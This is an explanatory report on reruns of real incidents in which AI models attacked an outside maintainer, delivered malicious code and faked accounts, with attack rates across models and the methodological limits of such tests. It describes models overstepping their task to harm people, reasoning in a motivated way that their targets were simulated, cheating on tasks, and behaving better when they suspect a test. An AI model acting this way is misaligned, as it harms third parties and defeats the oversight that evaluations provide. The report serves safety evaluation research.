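With about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every rerun. The investigators then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it attacked in 3 of 25 reruns (12%, with a plausible range of 4% to 30%). Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an instruction would normally come from the user or developer rather than a summary, so a model might give it less weight here than in practice.

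The investigators repeated the experiment with other models. Six of the seven often attacked in conditions where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the investigators instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

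Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs' transcripts contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered no and gave invalid reasons. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The investigators identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They interpret this as "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task.

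### The same model at very different rates

AISI also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at a security exercise, and the investigators recorded how often the model then tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
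| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the one for Opus 5.5. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, the main reason in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to register an account, so they might attack more often where it was easier. For the other models, the main reason was that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

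Anthropic had also tested newer models on the transcripts of its own incidents and in a simulation built to resemble them. Comparing the set-ups shows how much the measured rate depends on where the rerun starts and what investigators count. The figures in the first three rows are approximate.

| What the investigators measured | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued on the next turn, Mythos 5 transcript | 77% | 0% | 15% |
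| Continued on the next turn, internal model transcript | 62% | 100% | 25% |
| Continued on the next turn, Opus 4.7 transcript | 59–80% | 52% | 18% |
| At least one severely harmful act, Anthropic's simulation | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempted delivery of malicious code, AISI's scenarios | 60% | 1% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 has a high rate in every row, so its willingness to attack did not depend on one particular context. Opus 5's rate ranges from 0% to about 100%, so an overseer who reran only one transcript could have concluded that it always backs down or that it never does.

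Some of the variation comes from differences in what was counted. Anthropic's simulation included any of several serious acts, such as faking an identity, while AISI counted only the last stage of an attack. Anthropic's auditing model also tried to provoke misconduct, which probably raised Anthropic's rates.

The starting point probably matters too. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 frequently attacked when AISI resumed the July incident, where the summary described an attack already well under way, but they almost never attacked in AISI's new scenarios.

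### Why newer models attacked less

Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that Anthropic's newer models attacked much less. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the difference, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test.

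Anthropic's case rests partly on a separate test of biased reasoning, in which a grader scored models from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 early in its training to about 1.7 near the end. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to the training lowered such scores, although it could not identify a single cause of Mythos 5's behaviour. But this test also used simulated scenarios, so the scores could have improved because training made the model better at recognising simulations.

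AISI's doubts come from the models' written reasoning. In its 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models considered this much more often. From reading transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues judge that models generally do not attack when they suspect a test, and that this may partly explain the improvement in Opus 5.5. The newer models usually wrote that an attack would be wrong or out of scope, which fits Anthropic's explanation, but a model that suspected a test might well write the same thing.

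The single-turn reruns on old transcripts offer some support for Anthropic's reading. Those transcripts came from real incidents and contained no simulated results that could reveal an alignment test, yet Mythos 5.1 continued in only 15% to 25% of reruns. The evidence is limited because the newer model was shown another model's actions as if they were its own and may have treated them as unusual.

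### What the reruns could not reproduce

The investigators had to simulate the results of the agents' commands, which is the most basic difference between the reruns and the incidents. A model that called the internet simulated was therefore right in a rerun, though it had been wrong during the incidents. In Anthropic's simulation, every run with a severely harmful act also contained reasoning that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of such runs with Mythos 5, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but described the people as bots or actors. The investigators could not tell how many of these conclusions were biased and how many were good guesses from clues such as messages that read like a language model's writing.

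A rerun that starts late in a transcript also keeps whatever the model did earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that some misconduct in its reruns may be a continuation of that earlier misconduct. Starting from the beginning avoids this, but then the model may never reach the situation investigators want to study.

Drawing more samples does not always add much information. Anthropic paused Mythos 5's transcript at many actions and asked whether its behaviour could cause real harm. Answers from the same action were highly correlated, so extra answers there barely improved the precision. If investigators pause a run at $k$ actions and draw $m$ answers at each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers from the same action, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative is

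$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If investigators sample 50 answers at each of 20 actions, and answers at the same action have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 39 independent ones. Giving each draw an independent seed doesn't fix this, because the answers at each action still share a context. Thousands of resamples from a single incident have the same problem.

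Both bodies also used language models to grade the reruns, since there were too many for people to read. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both conditions similarly. This makes a change from 69% to zero easier to trust than a rate such as 0.3%, which a few wrong judgements could produce or conceal.

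AISI adds that its results come only from security exercises and may not apply to other kinds of work. It also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which it could not independently check.

### Models that suspect a test

Reruns can overestimate how often a model would attack real targets, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack more, expecting no real harm. They can also underestimate the danger if the model thinks someone is testing its conduct, since it may then attack less.

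AISI encountered the first problem with GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs that its command results were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left Astra out of their reruns of the July incident. They still recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because the attack on the maintainer was also accompanied by statements that the maintainer was simulated.

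The second problem, test awareness, is growing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and linked test awareness to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic did not report whether those choices made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

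Rerunning a task with an edited prompt can directly measure how test awareness affects behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task on which Claude models often cheated, saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and suspicion may not affect cheating on a task in the same way as it affects attacking a stranger. But the result suggests that test awareness has begun to change behaviour as well as written reasoning.

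If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a low attack rate in reruns can badly understate how often it attacks when it suspects nothing. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of reruns and never attacks in those. If it attacks in 1% of all reruns, it attacks in 25% of those where it suspects nothing. And if 100 reruns contain no attack, only about four of them show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. Four harmless runs are compatible with an attack rate of up to about 53%. Investigators can't reliably identify these runs by checking whether the model voiced suspicion, because it may suspect a test without saying so.

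The safest way to rerun a real incident is to give the same model the unedited transcript. Until its next action, the model has exactly the context it had during the incident, so nothing in that context distinguishes the rerun from the original, as the theory of indistinguishable tests requires. Any edit to the transcript weakens this guarantee, as does the first simulated command result. Short reruns are therefore the most trustworthy, but they can't show whether an agent that continues for one more action would stop within the next 200.
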